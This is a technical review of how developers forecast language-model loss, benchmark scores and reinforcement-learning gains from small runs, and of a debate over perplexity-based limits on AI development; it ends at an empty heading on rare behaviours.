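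The best small-scale recipe may also be impractical for a large run, because small batches require many more steps. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. The estimate extrapolates very far beyond the models it is based on, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but it shows why a developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches and accept a higher loss.

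Moonshot tried rewriting text instead of repeating it. An early version of Kimi K2 answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewritten versions. For the actual run, Moonshot rewrote each of the larger collections of text at most twice. It still regards rewriting as an open research problem, partly because the rewritten text may contain errors.

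### Very long training

Training a model on far more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio suggests can expose a failure that Chen and colleagues call a "time-bomb spike". They trained two 404-million-parameter models with different learning rates on 96 billion tokens each, or about 240 tokens per parameter. Their losses were nearly identical for most of training, but then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise and never recovered.

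The cause was a slow drift in the output logits. Only the differences between these scores affect a prediction, so adding 300 to all of them should change nothing. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 2.8, which makes the second 2.2 times as likely as the first. Adding 300 gives 302 and 302.8, but BF16 can represent only even numbers in that range, so both scores round to 302 and the tokens become equally likely.

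Adam causes the drift. The gradient for each token in the vocabulary is proportional to the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if that token came next. The probabilities add up to 1, and 1 is subtracted only once, so the gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change the average, across tokens, of the parameters that produce their scores. Adam rescales each token's gradient separately, by different amounts for common and rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and the average moves a little at every step.

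To test the role of rounding, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on about 570 tokens per parameter. Models with the lowest precision in the last layer failed first, and those with the usual mixture of precisions failed later. All five runs with full 32-bit precision in that layer stayed stable. Z-loss also prevented the failure, as did a simpler optimizer for the last layer.

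This problem builds up slowly, like an impurity in a recycling loop, so a larger trial wouldn't reveal it unless it also ran for long enough. A small trial can reveal it with little compute, as each of the 28-million-parameter runs took only about 2.7 × 10^18 operations. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so a developer who measures it could get a warning while the loss still looks normal. However, Chen and colleagues used very high learning rates and turned off weight decay, which would have delayed the problem. They acknowledge that their findings may not fully carry over to large models with ordinary settings.

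Long pretraining may also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) reports that a model with about a billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. A forecast of pretraining loss can't reveal this, because that loss can keep improving while the fine-tuned model gets worse. A small trial run can reveal it if the team gives the small model as many tokens per parameter as the large one will get, then fine-tunes it. The billion-parameter model had around 2,000 tokens per parameter or more, compared with 625 per active parameter for MAI-Base-2, so it is unclear how many large models come close to the problem.

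### Disappointing models and missed forecasts

When a news report describes a large model as disappointing, the model's loss may have been higher than forecast. Or the loss may have matched the forecast, but users noticed little improvement or the model cost too much to run. Only a loss that missed the forecast would be a failure of the scaling law.

Opinions on GPT-4.5 differ partly for this reason. On the day of its release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model was proof that scaling could continue. *GPT 4.5* calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" and argues that its abilities didn't justify its price of $75 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Chen's remark is about the trend as compute increases, and the criticism is largely about value for money, so both could be partly right. Neither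 gives the predicted and measured loss, which outsiders would need to judge the forecast.

OpenAI's staff said in the video that the loss of GPT models on unseen text is predictable. They also said that GPT-4.5 had "incredibly nuanced abilities" that nobody expected.

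## From loss to test scores

Test scores are harder to forecast than loss. Several teams have tried to use small models to predict how many exam questions a large model will answer correctly, or whether the programs it writes will run, but their results have been much less consistent than those for loss.

### Two ways to forecast a score

The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. In a direct forecast, the developer fits a formula that links accuracy to training compute and extends it to the large run.

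In a two-step forecast, the developer first predicts a loss, often the model's loss on the correct answers to the test. A second curve then converts that loss into accuracy. Accuracy starts at the level of guessing and can't pass 100%, so this curve is usually S-shaped. A common choice is the logistic curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the best possible score, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k is the steepness of the rise.

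The extra step is useful because small models often do no better on the test than guessing. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions with four options each will get about 25%, give or take 1.4 points. Two small models that have learned different amounts can therefore get the same score, but one may give the correct answers a higher probability and so have a lower loss.

The disadvantage is that any error in the predicted loss carries over into the score. Suppose a is 75 points and k is 10. An error of 0.02 in the loss then shifts the predicted accuracy by almost 4 points in the middle of the curve, but by less than 1 point at an accuracy of 95%.

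### GPT-4, Llama 3 and the first ladders

OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's results on the HumanEval programming test was direct. It used the pass rate, the share of a model's programs that work. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how well smaller models did on them. For each group it fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The accurate forecast that the GPT-4 Technical Report shows in detail was for the third-easiest group. The report describes the other forecasts as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It gives no error figures. The design avoids the trouble with guessing by leaving out problems that small models almost never solve, but a safety team would probably care most about problems of that kind.

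In 2024, Meta used two steps to forecast Llama 3's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It first used training runs of up to 10^22 operations to predict the loss on the correct answers for its largest model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly 4,000 times as many. It then converted the predicted loss to accuracy, using a curve fitted partly to its older Llama 2 models. The forecast accuracy was only slightly too low. The Llama 2 models helped because they were much stronger than the small trial models, and a developer building its first large model would have no such data to fit.

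In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre and colleagues trained 104 small and medium-sized models and used loss to predict the average error on 17 tests. Their forecast of this average for a model trained with about 20 times more compute was within 3% of the result. Their forecasts for single tests were much worse, and several were off by more than 10%. Forecasts that are too high and too low partly cancel in an average, so a developer can roughly predict a model's overall performance without being able to predict which tests it will do well on.

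In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2025), Bhagia and colleagues trained a ladder of models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to forecast the test scores of two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The ladder used about 1% of the compute of the targets. On four multiple-choice tests, the two-step forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. An early version of the paper also reported an average error of 6.9 points on four other tests. Scores on those tests often fluctuated between checkpoints, which would make them hard to forecast by any method.

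### Leaving the loss out

The case for direct forecasts comes mainly from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. It is almost the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of many pass rates and this formula takes the logarithm of one average.

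The formula has only two constants, but it produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model scores 62.5% on a test with four options per question. This is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, so Q is 0.5. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, a model with ten times the compute scores 78%, and one with a hundred times scores 88%. A tenth of the compute gives 44%, and a hundredth gives 30%.

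The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, with 20 tokens per parameter in the main experiment. It fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted twelve tests for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. The relative error was below 4% on each of the six multiple-choice tests, but about 10% on a set of school mathematics problems and 13% on one of the two coding tests. (Scores on that coding test were low, so 13% was only 1.5 points.)

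The same team also tried two-step forecasts and got relative errors of 6.4 to 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for the direct formula. This 2.0% doesn't match the 4.7% for the full set of tests. Averaging the paper's errors over the multiple-choice tests alone gives 1.9%, so the team may have left the mathematics and coding tests out of the comparison.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the weaker two-step results to compounding errors, since an error in the predicted loss grows when the second curve converts it into a test score. They write that the two-step curves often fitted the small runs better and still gave worse forecasts. On average, though, their figures show the two-step curves fitting the small runs less well than the direct formula did. So the particular curves they chose may be part of the problem, and the result doesn't settle which method is better in general. They also extrapolated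 by a factor of only 6.7, compared with Meta's 4,000.

The direct formula has to change when the ratio of tokens to parameters changes. The version for that case resembles the Chinchilla formula without its constant floor, and its relative error was 6.4% on runs not used to fit it. Another version, with an error of about 8%, predicts the chance that at least one of k attempts to write a program succeeds. Extra attempts helped larger models more.

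### What the 39% counts

Lourie, Hu and Cho reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Using the published results of Gadre and colleagues, they plotted scores on each of 46 tests against the perplexity of the models. They counted a test as predictable if its score, after a simple mathematical transformation, improved along a nearly straight line. This was true of 18 tests, or 39%. On the others, the score was erratic, stayed flat, got worse as models improved, or jumped suddenly.

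The 39% is therefore the share of tests with a regular trend, not the share of forecasts that came true. Every test also counts equally toward it, including some that may have been too hard for every model in the collection, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters. But it is harder to dismiss the paper's second finding, that changing the text used to measure perplexity, or other details of the experiment, could change the trend and even reverse which training data looked better.

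Krajewski and colleagues answer that scores become predictable once compute passes a threshold that differs from test to test, provided the mixture of training data stays the same. They fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. On this reading the two papers are compatible, since many of the irregular cases could be tests on which the models had barely started to improve.

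This answer narrows the claim a good deal, because a developer can forecast a score only after training some models that already do noticeably better than chance. For the hardest tests, those models may be expensive. Researchers could also explain away any failed forecast by saying that it relied on models below the threshold. The Apple team recommends that researchers state the threshold they used, which would help if they did so before seeing the result.

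### The wrong options matter too

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues identify the scoring of multiple-choice tests as one source of the irregular trends. The testing software usually takes the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the score depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one.

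Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04 but one of the wrong ones 0.05. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the correct answer is lower by 0.69, which is a big improvement.

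A model trained on more text about a subject may well give more probability to every plausible answer, including the wrong ones. A forecast based only on the correct answer doesn't account for this. Schaeffer and colleagues followed the calculation from the log-probability of the correct answer to accuracy and found that the relationship with compute weakened along the way, most of all once the wrong options were included. They suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

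The need to compare listed options can't fully explain poor forecasts. The Apple team's forecast errors were generally larger on tests where a model has to write out a number or a program, which list no options, than on multiple-choice tests.

### Using more than the average loss

If an average loss hides too much, a forecaster can use the probabilities of individual tokens instead. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues, including Lourie and Cho (2026), trained a small neural network to do this. It takes the probabilities a model gave to 256,000 tokens, plus the model's test scores so far, and predicts later scores. They trained it on 144 public runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks.

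The network predicted the rest of each new run from the first 20%. The new runs included models of up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. It also gave a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

Hu and colleagues helped the logistic curves by giving them the true future loss, but the comparison was still unfair to the curves because they did not use the new run's own early scores. This seems to have mattered a lot, since a version of the network given only the early scores, with no information about loss, beat the logistic curves on nine of the ten tests that the paper lists separately. Adding the token probabilities reduced the error further, for example from 0.9 to 0.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible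 endings to short passages.

Another way to get more detail is to measure how well a model predicts each step of a good solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run expert solutions through a model and record several measures at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the previous ones. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 possible indicators, or proxy metrics.

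The method worked well for comparing training datasets. A single indicator, computed from models with 4 to 90 million parameters, ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs the same way as billion-parameter models' test scores did. It required about one hundred-thousandth of the compute of a billion-parameter run. Ranking the datasets equally well by the small models' own test scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as using the indicator.

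Patel and colleagues forecast test scores using checkpoints from a single 7-billion-parameter run. They fitted curves to the early checkpoints and used them to predict scores at the last, which came about 18 times later in training. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 points with the chosen indicators, 5.9 with ordinary loss and 5.5 with compute. The indicators were the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, but their error never exceeded 7 points, while loss and compute were each off by 13 on a different test.

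This test seems to use the indicator's actual value at the final checkpoint. If so, it covers only the second step of a two-step forecast. The team extrapolated the indicators separately, over about a factor of four in compute, with an error of about 3% of their range. Nobody has yet shown that the curves hold from small models to large ones.

| Forecast | Method | Extrapolation in compute | Error |
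|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, coding problems | direct | 1,000 or more | no figure published |
| Llama 3, ARC Challenge | two-step | about 4,000 | slightly too low |
| Gadre and colleagues | two-step | about 20 | under 3% on an average of 17 tests |
| Bhagia and colleagues | two-step | all small runs together used about 1% of the target's compute | within 2 points on four tests, 6.9 on average on four others |
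| Krajewski and colleagues | direct | up to 6.7 | 2.0 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | neural network, from the first 20% of a run | up to 5, within one run | 2.0 points on average |
| Patel and colleagues | proxy metrics, from early checkpoints | 18, within one run | 2.4 points on average |

An error of 2 points is small when forecasting a 30-point rise in a score, but too large for choosing between two recipes whose scores differ by 1 point. When choosing between competing model configurations, the neural network was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic curves about 64%.

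### When the training text changes

All these forecasts assume that the large model learns from the same mixture of text as the small ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested what happens when the training data differ in *LLMs on the Line* (2025), using a large collection of models. Among models trained on the same data, those with equal loss on one kind of text had nearly equal losses on other text and on test questions. Model size, optimizer settings, and even replacing the usual transformer architecture with a quite different one had little effect on this relationship, but changing the training data shifted it.

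In an extreme case, the Apple team trained its models on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. Scores on general questions still rose with compute, but on code and mathematics the models did no better than chance, even at 6 × 10^21 operations. A model can therefore have a respectable loss on web text and no mathematical ability. A chemical engineer would expect the same of a plant that switched feedstocks, though none of these papers draws the comparison.

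Loss therefore predicts test scores fairly well within one developer's family of models but poorly across families. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text. The correlation between this ranking and the models' ranking on hard tests was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking the models by proxy metrics instead gave a correlation of 0.81. Differences in training data probably explain only part of the low correlation for loss, because these models had already been through post-training, which can also change a model's loss on web text.

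### Forecasts from other people's models

A researcher without the money to train a ladder of models can look for a trend among existing ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) with about 100 public models. They found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences between the models' test scores, and that each model family converted compute into those factors at its own rate. From GPT-4's results on simple tests, they could predict how well it would carry out tasks in several steps as an agent. This prediction requires the model's scores on the simple tests, so it can only be made after the model has been trained.

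The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extrapolates the trend over time. In its explanation of the method, it reports that frontier models improve by about 0.6 units a year on average, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the scale used for published scores, the same trend is about 16.6 points a year. Combined with data on training compute, the index can also help separate the effects of larger runs and better methods.

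Epoch AI calls the extended trend a naive forecast, and it serves a different purpose from a ladder of small models. It assumes that developers will keep improving their recipes and increasing their spending at the same pace. It can suggest what the best models will be like next year, but not whether one company's next run will be worth the money.

### Perplexity as a limit

This matters for Pachocki's November 2026 proposal for common limits on AI development, based partly on perplexity. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, and adds that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. The essay doesn't set the first limit or a starting date, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits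 on AI models*.

OpenAI's leaders took up the idea a week later. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, presents limits on superintelligence as a way to preserve human control, but argues that companies should keep building smarter AI.

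Small runs could help a company comply. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is about 3% of the loss, and the better loss forecasts have been accurate to half a percent. A developer with a stable recipe could therefore probably tell in advance whether a planned model would reach that range. Forecasting what a model in that range could do is much harder. In a post quoted by thezvi, written after Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

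Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with three objections, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

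Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured this effect across 19 reasoning models with public parameters. The loss of the base model (the model before post-training) and the release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on Epoch's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

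That "at most" matters because the estimate comes from a period with no limit. Kaplan's second objection is that companies would respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier for alignment. Progress at a fixed loss could then speed up. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from Anthropic's reply that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate would hold under a limit.

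The remaining objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. Conversely, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can have very low perplexity on a sequence that it predicts incorrectly. The proof concerns particular sequences, so it is a weaker argument against using average perplexity over a large body of text.

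Companies' reported losses can also differ without any attempt to cheat. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits words into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a model gives a word a probability of ¼ as a single token, the loss is 1.39. If the word is split into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of ½, the word's probability is still ¼, but the average loss per token is 0.69. Measuring loss per byte fixes this.

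Differences in training data are harder to correct for. OpenAI measured its losses on program code, and critics noted that newer models train on more code, which could exaggerate their progress. Ivanov got much the same result with web text, code and other material, so the choice of test text may not matter much for a trend across many models. It could matter more for a rule that limits loss, because the rule would apply to individual models. A company that trained heavily on code could reach the limit with a model that scores much lower on biology tests than another company's model with the same loss.

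The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for "perplexity and other measurements" from the start, and Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss alongside the ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The evidence on forecasting test scores supports using loss together with other measures. When one company keeps its data mixture stable, a falling loss is good evidence that its base models are improving, but weak evidence about which dangerous task a model will learn next. A limit based on loss would therefore also need direct tests of those tasks.

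## Sudden abilities, reinforcement learning and rare behaviours

A developer with an accurate loss forecast can still be surprised by the finished model. It may have an ability that every smaller model seemed to lack, or reinforcement learning may make it much more capable than the developer would expect from its pretraining loss. Once millions of people use it, some will send requests unlike any in the developer's tests.

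### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities emergent. If every model so far has scored zero on a task, extending the curve gives more zeros, so it can't be used to predict whether or when the score will rise.

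Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the task. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 50% of steps right solves about one problem in a thousand (0.5^10), and would very likely score zero on a test of 100 problems. At 70% per step it solves 3%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. The score therefore hardly changes as the model improves from 50% to 70% per step, but rises so much between 90% and 99% that the model can seem to have acquired a new ability. Measuring the probability the model gives to each correct step would have shown both improvements.

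This gives the developer something to extrapolate, provided the large model solves the problem in the same way as the small ones. A model that learns to check its work can correct wrong steps, so its success rate is higher than the tenth power of its accuracy per step.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, reply that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. For example, a program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't. They also found jumps when they used a smoother measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, this probability still stayed flat before rising. So the scoring explains some sudden abilities but probably not all.

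### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives an example called "hindsight neglect", from a contest to find such tasks. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. If a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, its average result is a loss of $85, so taking it is a mistake even if the person wins.

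In the solved examples that come before the question, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. A model that is good at picking up patterns may learn from them that a decision is right if it wins, while a weaker model guesses. OpenAI's larger models did worse than its smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier results would have predicted the wrong direction for GPT-4.

One plausible explanation is that models learn to copy the pattern in the examples before they learn to work out the odds reliably. The trend then reverses when they start relying on the second skill, which a chemical engineer would call a change of regime. This matters for safety because a bad tendency that has weakened with each larger model may not keep weakening, so a developer should test for it again in the new model.

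### Making small models show an ability early

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to forecast an ability while every available model still scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning weak models on examples of the task made the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in a less capable model. With more examples, it appeared at an even higher loss.

They describe the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

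score = b + s × max(L* − L, 0)

where L is the model's pretraining loss, b the score from guessing, s the slope, and L* the loss at which improvement begins. The starting point depends on m, the number of fine-tuning examples:

L* = k(log m)^α + c

The team fitted all the constants together, then reduced m to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a forecast of the loss at which a model will start to show the ability without fine-tuning.

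They tested the method on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a grammar test. Larger open models could already do all four, so the forecasts were retrospective. The predicted loss at which the ability appears was within 0.1 of the true value on every test, and often much closer. In some cases, the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear.

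An error of 0.1 in loss is substantial, though. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need nearly six times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. In the worst case, the error could therefore be larger than the fourfold lead.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that gives small models hints instead of extra training. The hint can be the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger "teacher" model helps choose each token. Scores rise smoothly with more help, even for models that score almost nothing without it.

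In its simplest form, their law is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃

where p is accuracy, C is training compute and H is the amount of help. Extra help has much the same effect as extra compute, and one unit of H is worth β₂/β₁ powers of ten of compute. The team fitted a version with an adjustable floor and ceiling to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to forecast how a large model would do alone.

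They tested it on Marin's Delphi models. Without hints, models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored close to zero on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upward scored above 7%. The law, fitted to models of up to 10^20 operations using a teacher that could see the solutions, predicted the 10^23 model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 operations only reduced its error to 12 points. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

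That forecast extrapolates over a factor of 1,000, far more than Snell's factor of four, although the large model already existed when the team made it. Both methods assume that helping a small model improves it in the same way as making it larger. This assumption would fail if the large model learned to do the task differently. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that hints substituted for scale at a roughly constant rate in the families they show in detail, but said this was more reasonable for some combinations of family and method than for others.

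Both methods also require someone to know the task in advance and have worked solutions or training examples for it, so neither can predict an ability that nobody thought to test. Forecasting whether a model will be able to help design a pathogen could mean writing such material, which the developer would then have to keep secure.

Snell's forecast has a practical advantage because it is stated as a loss. If a dangerous ability is expected to begin at a loss of 1.80, the developer can forecast whether the planned run will reach that loss, prepare safeguards beforehand, and start testing checkpoints at 1.90 to allow for error. The developer also needs safeguards with some margin, such as tight security and a staged release, for abilities nobody has listed. DuPont's spare fuel tubes at Hanford provided a similar margin.

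### Why returns from reinforcement learning level off

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a program checks the model's answers, and the usual measure of progress is the pass rate, here the share of attempts that succeed. The pass rate usually levels off well below 100% because some problems remain too hard for the model.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fit a curve with a ceiling:

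R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. With B at 1.7, the value from the paper's largest run, twice C_mid gives 76% of the possible gain and ten times C_mid gives 98%. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something that raises A.

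They had tried the kind of power law that works for pretraining. When they fitted it to a long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the predicted ceiling dropped to 74%. The levelling-off curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5% from both starting points, and the actual pass rate flattened near 65%.

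The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, using a recipe called ScaleRL. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. Refitting it to the entire run moved the ceiling only from 64.5% to 65.5%, within the margin of about 2 points that the team estimated from three repeated runs. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000.

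These forecasts were accurate, but they extended only two to three times beyond the data, which came from the first part of the same run. The developer had already completed half of the largest run before making its forecast. This method is closer to predicting a pretraining run from its own early loss curve than from a series of small models.

The curve is probably more useful for choosing a recipe. Smaller batches looked better early on but reached a lower ceiling. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A developer who compared scores after a short trial would have chosen wrongly both times. Numerical precision also mattered, because one program generates the attempts and another trains on them, and small rounding differences between the two can spoil the training signal. In an early version of the recipe, using 32-bit arithmetic in the last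 layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Khatri and colleagues could make forecasts only for stable recipes. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the system was cutting off more than 10% of answers for being too long. In their runs with small batches, the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training collection kept rising after scores on outside tests had stalled, so a correct forecast of the pass rate would have been misleading about the test scores.

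### Later tests of the curve

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, question whether a developer can find the ceiling early enough for it to be useful, because the curve flattens only late in a very long run and shorter runs can't determine the ceiling reliably. They instead use a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The line can't hold forever, since it eventually passes 100%, but it has fewer constants to get wrong.

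Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line with the levelling-off curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs on a model with 14 billion parameters, then continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the straight line did better for the run trained only on mathematics, while the levelling-off curve did better for the run trained on mathematics and code, where the straight line overpredicted by a growing margin. A developer could not have known from the early data which to trust. Both were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but much less so for coding and planning.

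Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did try to predict a large model from smaller ones. They trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that the logarithm of the error rate fell in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The slope depends on model size:

k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

Larger models learn faster, but the advantage fades as N passes N₀. With constants fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, the formula closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would improve, though that model is only about 2.3 times as large. The law also implies that the error rate falls to zero with unlimited compute, and the power law was wrong in the same way in Khatri's long run. The law probably works here because the runs ended before their curves flattened. Outside mathematics,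 the training had little effect on test scores, and on logic puzzles it made the larger models worse.

The longest extrapolation, over a factor of up to 100 in compute, comes from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). It reports that the average reward was too irregular to extrapolate, but that an Elo rating, the type of score used to rank chess players, rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. As with sudden abilities, the choice of measure affected how predictable progress looked.

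### What has to stay the same in reinforcement learning

Khatri's formula applies to one base model and one collection of training problems. A team that forecasts from a small model and then trains a large one changes the base model and, in effect, the problems too, because the same problems are easier for the large model.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three base models on problem sets of different difficulty. On problems that the base model already solved 30 to 60% of the time, training went best with added terms that kept the model's answers varied and its behaviour close to the original, but on problems it almost never solved, the same terms made training unstable. The best number of attempts per problem rose with compute, then levelled off at a value that depended on the model and the problems. The researchers found predictable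 trends only once they had a stable training recipe for each kind of problem.

A small model may therefore need one recipe and a large model the other, even when both practise on the same problems. To keep the small trial similar to the large run, the developer could choose problems by how often each model solves them, so that the small model practises on easier ones. This approach is an inference from the study, which didn't test it for forecasting.

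A developer deciding on safeguards before pretraining faces a harder problem because the base model doesn't exist yet. Shen and colleagues offer a possible solution in their chess experiments. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of moves that serve as reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at a small amount of reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 at 10,000 times as much. Models that had seen more games also improved faster.

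In principle, a developer could therefore forecast the pretraining loss from small runs and use it to forecast the score after a planned amount of reinforcement learning. Loss predicts the final score only if the amount and method of reinforcement learning stay fixed. They differed between GPT-4o and o1, so this is consistent with Kaplan's observation that the two models had almost the same loss but very different abilities. There is little evidence for larger models, because outside chess the team tested only checkpoints of a single billion-parameter mathematics model.

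Developers rarely keep the amount of reinforcement learning fixed for long. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Safeguards that suit the first version of a model may be too weak for a later version built on the same pretraining run. A developer should therefore make the forecast for the largest amount of reinforcement learning it might later apply, and repeat its safety tests after each major round.

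### Behaviours too rare for a test to catch

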